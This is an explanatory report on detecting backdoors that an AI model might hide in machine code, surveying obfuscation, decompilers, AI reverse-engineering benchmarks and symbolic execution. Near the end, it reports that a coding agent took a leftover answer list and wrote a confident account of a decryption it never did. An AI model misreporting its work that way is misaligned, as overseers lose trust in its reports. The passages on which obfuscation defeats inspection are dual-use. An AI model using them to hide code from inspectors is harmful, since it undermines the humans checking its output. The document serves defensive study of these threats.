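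The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that, for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to hiding as much as any obfuscation can (cited in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, 2026). Cryptographers proposed the first general construction in 2013, but its security rested on new and poorly understood assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then showed how to build iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had better reasons to trust.

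The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) covers programs that compute the same function, so it does not directly cover a clean program and a backdoored version of it. Cryptographers have extended the definition to some pairs of programs that differ on only a few inputs that are hard to find. A program with and without a well-guarded backdoor reasonably fits that description, so practical iO could, in principle, make the two versions impossible to tell apart.

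The obstacle is the computing resources that obfuscation requires. For a logical formula of size s, one early line of constructions produced obfuscated programs whose size grew as s^10.92, which later work reduced to s^5. Even at the lower rate, a formula of size 1,000 would produce a program with a size on the order of 10¹⁵. Program size grows far more slowly in newer constructions, in theory, but *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), which proposes one, still describes the technique as "far from practical". PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of a project to make it practical, lists obfuscation for at least 64 bits among its goals and puts its own completion at 10 percent. It was also unknown in December 2025 whether any version could withstand quantum computers, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025).

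For now, a model hiding code in a normal-sized binary would have to use ordinary obfuscation, which has no comparable proof of security. Even if indistinguishability obfuscation became practical, an inspector could still refuse obfuscated programs.

### Ordinary obfuscation against real detectors

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, tested how well ordinary obfuscation works against static tools. They wrote a program that rewrites compiled binaries, without needing their source code, so that an analyzer cannot determine certain constants. These include the addresses of jump targets and data, so the analyzer cannot determine which code runs next or which values it uses.

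The researchers applied the disguising tool to three email worms that every detector in the test had already recognized. Two of four commercial virus scanners then missed all three worms. The other two each caught two, mainly because they also matched bytes in the data section, which the tool had not disguised. A research detector that looked for behavior, namely a program copying its own file elsewhere, found none of the three.

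The rewritten programs remained usable. After rewriting, all 93 programs in a standard Linux collection passed the collection's 210 checks, and 11 of 774 Linux applications crashed. Code grew by 237 percent on average with the simpler form of the technique, and running time rose by about 50 percent in demanding tests.

Moser and colleagues then tied the hidden constants to 3SAT, an NP-complete logic puzzle, and argued that this made them provably hard for any static analyzer. Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, accepted the argument only for an analyzer that must be certain of its conclusions. The program works correctly only if the puzzles are unsolvable, and random puzzles with enough constraints almost always are. An analyzer can therefore recognize the type of puzzle and assume that it has no solution. For the kind of puzzle they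 studied, Sheridan and Sherr put the chance of wrongly discarding a solvable one at less than 6 in a million.

Moser and colleagues concluded that malware analysis should rely more on running programs, because disguising code does not hide what it does when it executes. This is good advice for worms, which act soon after they start, but it helps much less with a backdoor that waits for a secret input.

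They also considered flagging every binary that shows signs of obfuscation, but warned that this would produce false positives, because companies obfuscate legitimate software to protect their intellectual property. A buyer who commissions a program from a model can forbid obfuscation, but it is then hard to tell obfuscation from unusual optimization. The 2007 tests don't help with this, because they used malware that people had written and compiled in the usual way.

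### No complete definition of malice

Even if a tool could decide any question about a program's behavior, the inspector would still have to know what to ask. One basic challenge that Fraser lists is to define "not malicious" in terms of properties that a tool can demonstrate.

In the slides' example, a Sudoku game and a map application both read the phone's location and use the network, but only the map needs to. Cohen's definition of a virus raises the same problem because it includes a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, even though its users want it to do that.

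Careful specification reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fraser's evidence is LOCK, a project from 1987 to 1992 to build a secure computer system and a mail guard based on it. The developers used formal methods, stating security properties mathematically and trying to prove that the system had them. This mostly manual work uncovered 68 percent of the security flaws found. According to an explanation quoted in the slides, such proofs are only as useful as the modeled properties are complete. Fraser adds that LOCK's goal, keeping information at different levels of secrecy apart, was probably far easier to describe than what people want from software today.

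The 68 percent figure covers only flaws that somebody found, so the share of all flaws may have been lower. LOCK also provides little evidence about deliberate concealment, because a hider who knew which properties the inspector planned to prove could choose a payload that violated none of them.

DARPA's later program on device software, VET, therefore started by identifying broad classes of malicious behavior to look for, then tried to rule them out. This gives the inspector a checklist, but Fraser concedes that nobody can easily claim to have thought of every malicious scenario.

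A test program made for an earlier DARPA project shows how small the difference between normal and malicious behavior can be. Noiz2 was a video game of about 10,000 lines that spent 30 seconds searching the local network for other players. A hidden trigger extended the search to eight hours, long enough for the user to carry the phone into a protected area, where the game would map the network. A specification that allowed the game to "search for players" would permit both the 30-second and the eight-hour search. Adding a 30-second limit to the specification would rule out the backdoor, but someone would have to think of that limit beforehand.

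## Decompilation and the AI agents that read its output

Analysts usually read a decompiler's output, called pseudocode, instead of reading machine code byte by byte. AI agents mostly do the same, usually with Ghidra or its commercial rival IDA Pro, according to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026). The C-like pseudocode suits them because language models handle C better than assembly, as Poncu, Pintilie and colleagues note in *C-ing Clearly* (2025).

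A backdoor can escape inspection of decompiled code in two ways. The decompiler may mistranslate or omit the backdoor's code, or the pseudocode may be accurate but the reader may not notice anything wrong. Research on decompilers deals with translation errors, while the newer tests of AI agents mostly show how well the agents read pseudocode.

### How a decompiler works

Conventional decompilers work in stages, and a mistake at one stage carries over to the next. Abusabha and Hwang, who reviewed 66 studies in August 2026, trace this design to the 1990s.

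The decompiler first splits the file into instructions. It then translates each instruction into an internal language (Ghidra's is P-code) so that the later stages can treat all processors alike. A disassembly error, or a wrong or incomplete definition of an instruction in the internal language, causes errors in every later stage.

The next step is control-flow recovery, which works out what code can run after what. It produces a graph in which each node is a stretch of instructions that always run together and each arrow is a possible jump. In the `sudo` example, one node compares the input with `let_me_in`. One arrow from that node leads to the instruction that overwrites the verdict, and another skips that instruction.

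Decompilers have trouble with indirect jumps, where the program computes the destination as it runs. If the decompiler finds too few destinations, its output leaves out some code, and if it allows for too many, the output includes paths the program can never take. Missing code is worse because an inspector can at least read a false path and may be able to dismiss it. A decompiler that fails to recover one function may also fail on the functions that call it.

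Machine code has no variables, only registers and memory addresses, so the decompiler has to reconstruct variables and their types from how the program uses each location. For example, a value passed to a function that compares text is presumably the address of some text. These inferences are less reliable when the compiler has optimized the code or when the program reaches the same memory through several addresses. Abusabha and Hwang add that decompilers often neglect global variables and custom data layouts. This can make backdoors harder to find, because a server may well record that a user has logged in as one field of a larger structure. In the decompiled code, a payload that changes that field can look like a number written at some offset from an address.

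Finally, the decompiler turns the graph into `if` statements and loops, simplifies the expressions and prints the result. Jumps that fit no pattern come out as `goto`. Some methods remove most `goto` statements, but they may duplicate code or put readability ahead of correctness.

For the `sudo` backdoor, the output would look roughly like this, assuming that `AUTH_SUCCESS` stands for the number 0:

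```
iVar1 = FUN_00105c40(param_1);
iVar2 = strcmp(param_1, "let_me_in");
if (iVar2 == 0) {
    iVar1 = 0;
}
return iVar1;
```

Anyone who reads C would notice the password. The name `strcmp` survives if the program loads that function from a system library, because it has to look it up by name. But these lines don't show that 0 means success. To learn that, the reader has to find the code that calls the function containing these lines and see that it treats 0 as a valid login.

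Several of these stages rely on patterns that compilers produce. One decompiler, SAILR, recognizes particular compiler optimizations and undoes them. Others keep lists of idioms, the odd instruction sequences that compilers use for common operations. Researchers build these lists by running compilers and collecting the output. The research is also narrow. Of the studies, 40 used GCC and 20 used Clang. Most assumed well-formed files from a standard compiler, and only four tested obfuscated code.

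None of this covers machine code that a model writes directly. The decompiler's stages would still run, since they only need valid instructions. The output would probably contain more `goto` jumps, more unexplained arithmetic and more functions with the wrong parameters, because a model that writes a whole program doesn't have to follow the usual conventions for passing values between functions. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse the output gets.

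### Testing the translation

The usual way to test a decompiler is to recompile its output and check that the new program behaves like the original. To test the research decompilers Phoenix and DREAM, their developers put decompiled functions back into the original source code and ran the program's tests.

Newer tools generate their own test programs. DecFuzzer produces variants of a program that should give the same results on certain inputs, so a difference in results after decompilation points to an error. Its developers tested mainly unoptimized x86 code and left out structures and arrays, which are common in real programs. Bin2Wrong also varies the compiler and its settings, and it exposed errors that the standard optimization levels don't trigger.

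Another approach compares the two programs symbolically instead of running them on particular inputs. D-Helix checks that both return equivalent results, so it can miss differences in what a function does before it returns. This is a serious gap for detecting backdoors, because a payload can copy a file to an outside server without changing any return value. DiscScope also compares intermediate states. Both tools need decompiled code that compiles, but decompiled code often doesn't compile until it is repaired.

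These methods test decompilers for bugs. They don't certify that the pseudocode for a particular binary is accurate, and Abusabha and Hwang found little work on that problem. An inspector could recompile the pseudocode and compare its behavior with the original's, but the test inputs would almost certainly not include the secret password that triggers a backdoor. Without that password, the two programs would give the same outputs even if the decompiler had left the backdoor out.

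It is hard to say how often decompilers go wrong in practice. Dramko and colleagues compared the output of four decompilers, including Ghidra, with the original C code and sorted the defects into 15 categories and 52 subcategories. Some defects, such as redundant expressions, only make the code tedious to read, but others, such as incorrect return behavior, change its meaning. FoxDec, a research decompiler, is designed primarily for correctness and verifies its control-flow recovery with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

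Language models can also decompile code. LLM4Decompile, a family of open models, either writes C from assembly or cleans up Ghidra's output. The results often read like code a person wrote. But a model that generates text freely can make more kinds of errors than a decompiler that follows fixed rules, and those errors may well make a function look more typical than it is. This could hide the unusual branch an inspector is looking for.

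### BinaryAudit

In February 2026 Grabowski and colleagues launched BinaryAudit, the benchmark behind their backdoor experiments. They inserted backdoors by hand, without heavy obfuscation, into four open-source programs, then compiled the modified programs. The four were lighttpd, a web server; Dropbear, which handles remote logins; dnsmasq, which assigns addresses on a local network; and Sozu, a load balancer written in Rust.

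The agents got executables without source code, along with Ghidra, a second free tool called Radare2 and some standard utilities. In most tasks, they had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. In a few, they got three binaries and only had to say which ones were backdoored. These tasks were no easier, although the researchers had expected them to be.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best at launch, solving 49 percent of the detection tasks, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 44 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 at 37 percent.

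In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 took less than five minutes to find a backdoor planted in the web server lighttpd. The backdoor runs the contents of an undocumented request header, `X-Forwarded-Debug`, as a command. Claude first searched the program and its 26 libraries for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each library imports and noticed `popen`, which runs commands. It traced the call to a function named `li_check_debug_header`, decompiled that function and confirmed that the main program used it.

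This was a sensible investigation, but the function's name helped a great deal. The name had survived in the library, although the agents were supposed to work without debug symbols, and the model's output described a "debug header" function calling `popen` as a classic backdoor pattern. A model that hid a backdoor on purpose would probably not leave such a revealing name on it.

The dnsmasq failure involved a version of the option 224 backdoor that passes the option's contents to the command shell. Early in its search, Claude Opus 4.6 found the text `/bin/sh`, the shell's name, traced it to the right function, and saw the call that runs a command. It concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's normal feature for running scripts, which does exist, and moved on. It never checked where the command came from, which was a packet that a client had sent over the network.

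In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the model had found the payload and ignored the input source. The model had the evidence, so the decompiler was not to blame. But the model passes the basic dnsmasq task in 67 percent of runs, according to *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, a results page from Quesma, the company that runs the benchmark. Two rivals passed it every time, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* and *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh*.

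More often, the agents searched badly. The binaries contain hundreds or thousands of functions, and a backdoor may take up a dozen lines. A human expert would start with code that handles network data or passwords, but the agents often decompiled functions at random or searched for obvious words such as `system`. Some reached the limit of how much text they could process while reading harmless libraries.

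The choice of programs also kept the decompiler's failures out of the results. Grabowski and colleagues tried Caddy, a 50-megabyte web server written in Go. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load it and still produced incorrect data, while IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code. The researchers restricted agents to free tools, so they left out Go and tested mostly C programs, which free decompilers handle well.

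### False alarms and small samples

Agents also have to recognize when a program is clean. Some of the false reports behind the 28 percent rate at launch were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server took the value of its `max-cache-ttl` option, which sets how long to keep certain records, and ran it as a command. The report included the option's number, the memory offset and the address of the function responsible. In the source code, the server only reads the value as a number.

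The models differ a lot in this respect. The leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists two as the best compromises. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 percent of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17 percent of clean tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46 percent and raised no false alarms.

GPT-5.2-Codex is the better choice for almost any real use, because three percentage points of recall matter much less than 17 points of false alarms, especially when backdoors are rare. But its record of zero false alarms comes from only about 24 runs, since the benchmark has eight clean-binary tasks and ran each about three times per model. Even if the runs were independent, a model with a true false-alarm rate of 12 percent would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. To show that a detector stays below the 0.001 percent false-alarm rate that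 Grabowski and colleagues want, a tester would need to run it on around 300,000 clean binaries without a single false alarm.

A model's results also depend on the software it runs in and its reasoning setting. In a February 2026 discussion of the benchmark on Hacker News, a reader reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had found one of the dnsmasq backdoors on the first attempt when run in OpenAI's own agent program. At the time, Quesma's leaderboard showed OpenAI's models scoring zero on that task. The team reran the model with more reasoning, still in the original setup, and it ranked among the top models. On the current leaderboard, it scores 9 percent without the extra reasoning and 46 percent with it.

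All the models listed date from early 2026 or earlier. The benchmark has no published results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or other newer models, so 49 percent is probably out of date as an estimate of what agents can find.

### Were the tasks too easy?

One Hacker News commenter dismissed the results, arguing that any competent attacker would hide the names of imported functions and disguise the text in the binary, after which "the success rate will immediately drop to zero". One of the benchmark's creators agreed that the tasks were "entry level" but thought it notable that models could do them at all, and called the benchmark a starting point.

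The lighttpd and dnsmasq cases support the objection, since the model started from this kind of clue in both. But the prediction of zero was too pessimistic. BinaryAudit includes dnsmasq variants labeled "obfuscated", and Claude Opus 4.6 passed the basic one in 67 percent of runs, the same as without obfuscation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex passed it every time. The disguise was mild, however. In a variant that starts the shell less conspicuously, Opus 4.6 passed 33 percent of runs without obfuscation and none with it.

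A backdoor like the one in `sudo` is a harder test of the objection because its payload only changes the result of a check, without running a command or using any suspicious function. BinaryAudit's nearest equivalent is a set of backdoored copies of Dropbear with altered login code. Opus 4.6 passed two of these tasks in 67 percent of runs and failed a third task in every run.

Even the 67 percent may overstate the model's ability. A Hacker News reader with reverse-engineering experience reran one of the two and watched the model work. Before looking at the binary, Claude said it would start with the password-checking functions because backdoors are often put there, and the first one it examined contained the backdoor. In the task that no run solved, the backdoor is in a different function. The benchmark checks only the address, so an agent can pass by naming the right function even if it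 invents the explanation.

Results on the clean copies of Dropbear support the same conclusion. Opus 4.6 failed every run on one copy and two-thirds of the runs on the other. If a model reports a backdoor in login code almost regardless of whether there is one, an inspector learns very little from its report. GPT-5.2-Codex passed every run on both copies, so the weakness is in Opus 4.6 and not in the method.

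The creators' defense is reasonable for a test of whether agents can do a basic version of an expert's job, but it doesn't help someone who has to look for well-hidden backdoors. Making the backdoors easy to find also doesn't explain the false alarms on clean programs.

### ReverseEngBench

ReverseEngBench, also called SRE-Bench, is a much harder test that appeared in August 2026. It measures whether agents can work out what an unfamiliar binary does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the benchmark's 19 programs from scratch. The programs average about 16,900 lines, and none of their source code is public.

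The secrecy matters because models may recognize published programs. The researchers made a compressor by changing about 200 lines of a public one, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved every version in around ten minutes for two or three dollars. But GPT-5.5 solved only three of the eight versions of the benchmark's own compressor. BinaryAudit's programs are all public, so familiarity may have raised the models' scores, although it seems to have misled the model in the dnsmasq case. A program that a model has just written for a customer would be unfamiliar to everyone.

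The 19 programs fall into five domains. The team compiled them with different settings and protected some of them against analysis, which gave 262 binaries with six tasks each, or 1,572 tasks. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), the benchmark's results page, gives these averages for two leading models of the summer:

| Domain | What the agent had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol: score out of 6 (fully solved) | Claude Opus 5: score out of 6 (fully solved) |
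|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | Communicate with a server in an unknown protocol | 4.42 (66%) | 3.00 (38%) |
| File format | Write a decoder for an unknown archive format | 4.16 (44%) | 1.61 (6%) |
| Game | Set off hidden behaviors | 3.52 (0%) | 2.28 (0%) |
| Malware | Write a tool that removes the malware's effects | 2.06 (8%) | 0.31 (0%) |
| Firmware | Take control of a locked device | 5.00 (83%) | 4.67 (67%) |

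The firmware figures come from only six binaries. The malware figures partly reflect strict grading, since a cleanup tool received no credit for a family of malicious effects if it also damaged harmless files.

The game domain comes closest to hunting for backdoors. Each game contains six behaviors that never occur in normal play and that the manual doesn't mention. The game shows no message and plays no sound when one is triggered. To earn a point, the agent had to work out the trigger condition from the binary and submit a series of moves that met it. A checking program then replayed the moves. The developers also added decoys, which are ordinary game features built from the same kinds of unusual code as the hidden behaviors.

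Neither model in the table found all six behaviors in any game binary, although GPT-5.6 Sol found more than half on average. An early version of the benchmark was accidentally easier because one hidden behavior's internal name was still in the binary as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching for that name. The developers removed the name and added a check for similar leaks.

These results were out of date by autumn. Spence and colleagues report a second round in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their models without safety restrictions or spending limits, a setting that customers don't get. GPT-6 Astra's 88.0 percent at the first attempt comes from that round, in which Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1 percent. Given four attempts at each binary, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 260 of the 262 binaries (99.2 percent) at least once. It therefore found all six hidden behaviors in at least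 one attempt for at least 62 of the 64 game binaries.

This is the best public evidence so far that an AI agent can find hidden triggers in machine code, but the test differed from a real inspection in important ways. The agents knew the games contained hidden behaviors, and the test included no clean games to measure false alarms on. The developers made sure every trigger was discoverable, which ruled out the hash-protected kind that no search can find. People wrote the games, and ordinary compilers translated them. Commercial programs can be far larger than 17,000 lines.

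Customers may have trouble getting such results. The public version of GPT-6 Astra produced no gradable result for 81 of the 262 binaries, including every game and every piece of firmware, mostly because it refused on security grounds. An inspector using a commercial model would probably need special access.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Public GPT-6 Astra averaged 18 minutes and $13.50 per binary. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than three times as much and produced worse results.

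### Protected and obfuscated code

Half of the non-firmware binaries in ReverseEngBench have anti-analysis protection, which scrambles the structure of the code, keeps parts of the program encrypted until they run, and checks for debuggers. Vals AI reported in August that this protection roughly halved the success rate.

In the later figures, the effect of protection varied widely by model. Protecting the binaries cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 0.10 points, though its cost per point was 1.5 times as high as on plain binaries.

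Missing names also hurt the weaker models most. Stripping the names of functions and variables lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71 percent and those of the next three by 10 to 15 percent, but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. Machine code that a model writes directly may never have had such names, so weaker agents would probably do badly on it. Compiler optimization, which gives human analysts a lot of trouble, hardly affected the four strongest models. This is mildly encouraging for analyzing optimized code that a model writes, though the model's optimizations may be less familiar than a compiler's.

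Agents can try to undo the obfuscation before they look for a backdoor. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested how well models from 2024 and 2025 could do this on decompiled functions from short C and C++ programs, obfuscated with combinations of up to six methods. The researchers couldn't run the resulting pseudocode, so they used a learned similarity score and details such as the functions called and the values returned to estimate how much of the meaning a model had preserved.

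A small model trained specifically for this work scored 78.24 percent with one method at a time, but only 58.30 percent with all six. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, scored 62.89 percent with all six.

In the same study, when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote obfuscated code without examples to follow, a standard measure of reading effort fell by about two-thirds. But the rewritten code was slightly less similar in meaning to the original than the obfuscated code had been, at 69.72 percent against 71.65. The similarity score is only a proxy and the difference is small, but the result shows that code can become much easier to read without becoming more faithful to the original. If the model dropped an odd-looking branch that contained a backdoor, an inspector reading the rewritten code would not see it.

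However, agents don't always undo obfuscation. Over a couple of weeks in 2026, the security company Quarkslab gave protected ARM binaries to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it to recover the hidden text inside. The agent bypassed each protection without defeating it, typically by finding the routine that decoded the text, copying it out and running it separately.

That method is a good way to recover a hidden message, and it would also help an inspector who has found a suspicious routine and wants to know what it produces. It is much less useful for showing that a program contains nothing else, because the agent can get its answer without understanding the rest of the protected code.

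Quarkslab also found that the agent's reports sounded equally confident whether it had done the work or made it up. In one session, the researchers had accidentally left the list of answers in the agent's working folder. The agent took the answers and wrote a fluent account of a decryption it had never performed. Its answers were correct, so a test that checked only the answers would have passed it.

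The same problem affects strong models on ReverseEngBench. GPT-6 Astra failed to get full marks in 126 of its 1,048 attempts, and for 69 binaries it produced both successful and unsuccessful solutions. The benchmark's private grader could distinguish them, but an inspector has no such grader and would have to choose between conflicting reports.

The inspector can check a positive finding fairly easily by asking the agent for the input that sets off the backdoor and running the program on it, as the game benchmark does. In the `sudo` example, this means typing `let_me_in` and seeing whether the login succeeds. BinaryAudit asks only for an address because many models refuse to try out a backdoor, as one of its creators explained on Hacker News. The inspector can't run a similar test when the agent reports that it found nothing. Running the agent again or using a different model may not help,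 because several agents could make the same mistake of dismissing a shell call as a normal feature.

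## Symbolic execution

An inspector can confirm a reported backdoor by running the program on the input that triggers it. Symbolic execution calculates such inputs from the program's instructions, so it doesn't depend on a reader noticing an odd-looking branch. Researchers proposed the method in the 1970s, but the theorem provers of the time were too weak for it. It became practical once better constraint solvers appeared, according to Bailey and Nicholas's survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025).

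### From a branch to an input

An ordinary run gives each input a value, such as x = 4. A symbolic run leaves x unknown and records everything the program computes from it as a formula. Take this fragment:

```
y = 3 * x + 7;
if (y == 52) {
    payload();
}
```

After the first line, the tool stores y as 3x + 7. At the `if`, either outcome is possible, so the tool splits the run in two and notes what must be true for each half:

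- the payload runs if 3x + 7 = 52
- the program skips it if 3x + 7 ≠ 52

These formulas are path conditions. A longer path has one formula for every branch that depends on the input, and all of them must hold together. The tool passes them to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the formulas or proves that none exist. Here the solver returns x = 15. Guessing 32-bit numbers at random would take about four billion tries on average. If an earlier branch had required x < 10, the solver would have shown that the payload can never run on that path.

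A symbolic execution tool first translates a binary's machine instructions into a simpler internal language, much as a decompiler does. It doesn't need to recover variable names or readable loops.

In the backdoored `sudo`, the unknowns are the bytes of the password, p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Two kinds of path end in a successful login:

- the password passes the real check, which depends on data stored outside the program
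- p₀ = `l`, p₁ = `e`, p₂ = `t`, and so on up to p₈ = `n`, followed by the zero byte that ends a string

The solver returns `let_me_in`, the only password that satisfies the second set of conditions. Disguising the text in the file would not help much, because the solver works back through whatever simple arithmetic undoes the disguise. *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (Ollivier, Bardin and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that checks 11 characters, each disguised by a simple bit operation. Working from the binary, a tool called BINSEC found the right input and explored every path in 0.3 seconds.

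However, the solver treats both sides of a branch alike. It can produce the input that leads to a payload, but someone has to specify which outcomes would be a problem.

### Where the method runs out

The best-known limit is path explosion. Each branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths, so 40 independent branches give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand paths per second, exploring them all would take about 35 years, and real programs have far more than 40 branches. Tools therefore merge similar paths, abandon unpromising ones or stop at a certain depth. Merging is fairly safe, but a tool that abandons paths may miss the one that contains the backdoor.

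Loops can greatly increase the number of paths. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) describes code in the image library libtiff that reads a 16-bit number from a file and repeats a step that many times. A symbolic execution tool may have to consider a separate path for each possible count, up to 65,535. Tools usually cap the number of repetitions, so they miss any trigger that needs more.

Symbolic execution also becomes harder when an unknown value determines where the program reads memory. If the program looks up `table[x]` and `x` is unknown, the result could be any entry in the table, and the tool has to consider every entry. Several such lookups along one path multiply the possibilities.

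Programs also call the operating system, for example to get the time, read files or receive network data. The code that handles these calls is outside the binary, so the tool needs a model of it. angr, a widely used tool for binaries, replaces many of these calls with short Python functions. If the model always returns the same date, the tool will never reach the payload of a time bomb set for another day. S²E avoids most of this modeling by running the complete operating system in a virtual machine and executing only selected code symbolically, but it is slow and complicated to set up.

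Finally, the solver may fail. Multiplying unknowns together or using decimal numbers can make a formula very hard to solve, and a sound cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible unless the input is guessable. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) notes that when the solver runs out of time, the tool must abandon the path even if a suitable input exists. A timeout therefore doesn't prove that the code is unreachable.

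Many tools reduce these problems by mixing symbolic execution with ordinary runs, which supply concrete values wherever the formulas get too difficult. Others add fuzzing, the method that Kokkonis and colleagues adapted to find backdoors, because it tries inputs much faster. Bailey and Nicholas report that one such combination, Driller, found crashes in 77 of 126 test binaries, while the fuzzer alone found them in 68 and angr alone in 16. Because these figures count crashes, they provide little evidence about how well the tools find backdoors.

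### Firmalice: finding a way past the login

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built Firmalice to find login bypasses in firmware. It narrows the problem by analyzing only code that leads to an operation that should require a login, and by using a precise test for whether a path to that operation is a backdoor.

The analyst gives Firmalice the firmware and a security policy, which states what the device must not do for someone who hasn't logged in. The policy can name text that the device must not display, an action it must not take, such as opening the camera's device file, or a region of memory it must not access. An analyst who already knows the code can also give the address of a function. Firmalice searches the binary for the instructions that carry out the forbidden operation.

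Firmalice next slices the program. It works out which instructions influence which others, then traces backward from the forbidden operation to the point where input enters the program, keeping only what can affect whether the operation happens. It then runs this slice symbolically. To keep common library routines from adding paths of their own, Firmalice uses ready-made descriptions of 49 standard C functions, which it recognizes in the binary by testing how they behave.

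For each path that reaches the operation, Firmalice uses the solver to find which inputs lead there. In a proper login, the program compares the password with a stored value that isn't in the firmware, which leaves many possible passwords. If only one input fits, anyone with a copy of the firmware could work it out, so Firmalice reports a bypass and prints the input. Given a policy against running commands for unauthenticated users, it would print `let_me_in` for the backdoored `sudo`.

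Firmalice also accounts for information that the device reveals. For example, if a device displays its serial number before login and accepts a password calculated from it, Firmalice treats the serial number as known to the attacker and can produce a function that calculates the password.

The test ignores intent, so a forgotten debugging password or a missing login check also counts as a bypass.

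Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tried Firmalice on three products. A basic block is a stretch of instructions that always run together:

| Device | Basic blocks in firmware | Basic blocks in slice | Time for symbolic execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider ION 8600 smart meter | 74,808 | 1,144 | 12 minutes | No bypass for someone without a valid login |
| 3S Vision N5072 security camera | 10,354 | 212 | 26 minutes | Hard-coded username and password |
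| Dell 1130n printer | 151,005 | 532 | 11 hours 45 minutes | Network packet that gives administrator access |

Firmalice found no backdoor in the smart meter's firmware. This surprised Firmalice's developers, because a security researcher had presented a backdoor in that model, and they had understood that anyone could use it over the internet. They assumed that Firmalice had missed something, so they went through the firmware by hand and tried the backdoor on a real meter. The hard-coded password worked only for someone who had already logged in with valid credentials, and the researcher confirmed this. Firmalice had explored every path in the slice, so its negative result was much stronger evidence than one from a search that ran out of time.

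Three devices are a very small sample, though. The team chose them because people had already found their backdoors by hand, and it wrote a separate policy for each one. So the experiment doesn't show how often Firmalice would find an unknown backdoor, or how many false alarms it would raise on clean firmware.

Firmalice misses a fixed password that the firmware stores only as a hash. It treats a login as proper if more than one input fits, so it also misses a backdoor that accepts several passwords, such as any number divisible by 10. A backdoor inside a library function that Firmalice has replaced with a ready-made description also passes as a proper login.

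Path conditions don't depend on who wrote the instructions, so the basic method should also work on machine code written by a model. The shortcuts are less certain to work. If a model writes its own string comparison in an unusual way, Firmalice might recognize fewer functions and have to explore more paths. An irregular program might also be harder to slice. No published test has measured either effect.

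### Small programs with one hidden condition

*On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) introduces 62 very small test programs, because large programs make it hard to tell why a tool failed. Each program contains a "logic bomb", code that runs only under a particular condition, and one known difficulty in working out which input meets that condition. A tool passes if it produces an input that makes the hidden code run.

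They tested angr and Triton, which work on binaries, and KLEE, which needs source code. With five minutes per program, angr solved 21 cases, KLEE nine and Triton three:

| Difficulty | Cases | angr | KLEE | Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory addressed by an unknown value | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Value passed along by an indirect route, such as a file | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to library functions | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
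| Jump to a computed address | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Decimal numbers | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers too large for their storage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Input that overruns its memory | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition on something other than the input, such as a process number | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel threads | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loops | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information looked up outside the program | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
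| Cryptographic functions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More time hardly helped. Raising the limit from one minute to five let angr solve five more cases, but no tool solved any more with 30 minutes. The programs are too short for size to explain the failures, so the tools evidently lacked a way to handle the difficulty itself.

Some of the zeros understate what the tools can do. In the seven cases where the condition depends on something other than the input, the tools didn't identify which value to treat as unknown. One of those programs checks the number that the operating system assigns to each running process. An analyst who noticed this could tell the tool to treat that number as unknown, but an inspector who doesn't know what the trigger depends on might not think to do so.

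Two other results also matter for hidden code. Jumps to computed addresses (fourth row) are common in machine code, and angr solved only half of those cases. Some bugdoors work by overrunning memory (seventh row), and angr solved only the simplest of those three cases.

### What obfuscation costs the tools

Standard obfuscation slows symbolic execution less than one might expect. Ollivier and colleagues tested two common methods on 46 small programs, one that hides branching and one that complicates arithmetic. Neither slowed the symbolic execution tool KLEE by more than a factor of 10. KLEE needed at most 33 seconds for each original program, so it could still finish the obfuscated versions in minutes.

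They then tried protection designed specifically against symbolic execution. On ten programs with a secret input, they ran KLEE, Triton and BINSEC under three conditions:

| Version of the programs | Time limit | Secrets found by each tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 10 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| One layer of standard protection | 5 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| Standard layer plus the specific protection | 24 hours | 0 of 10 |

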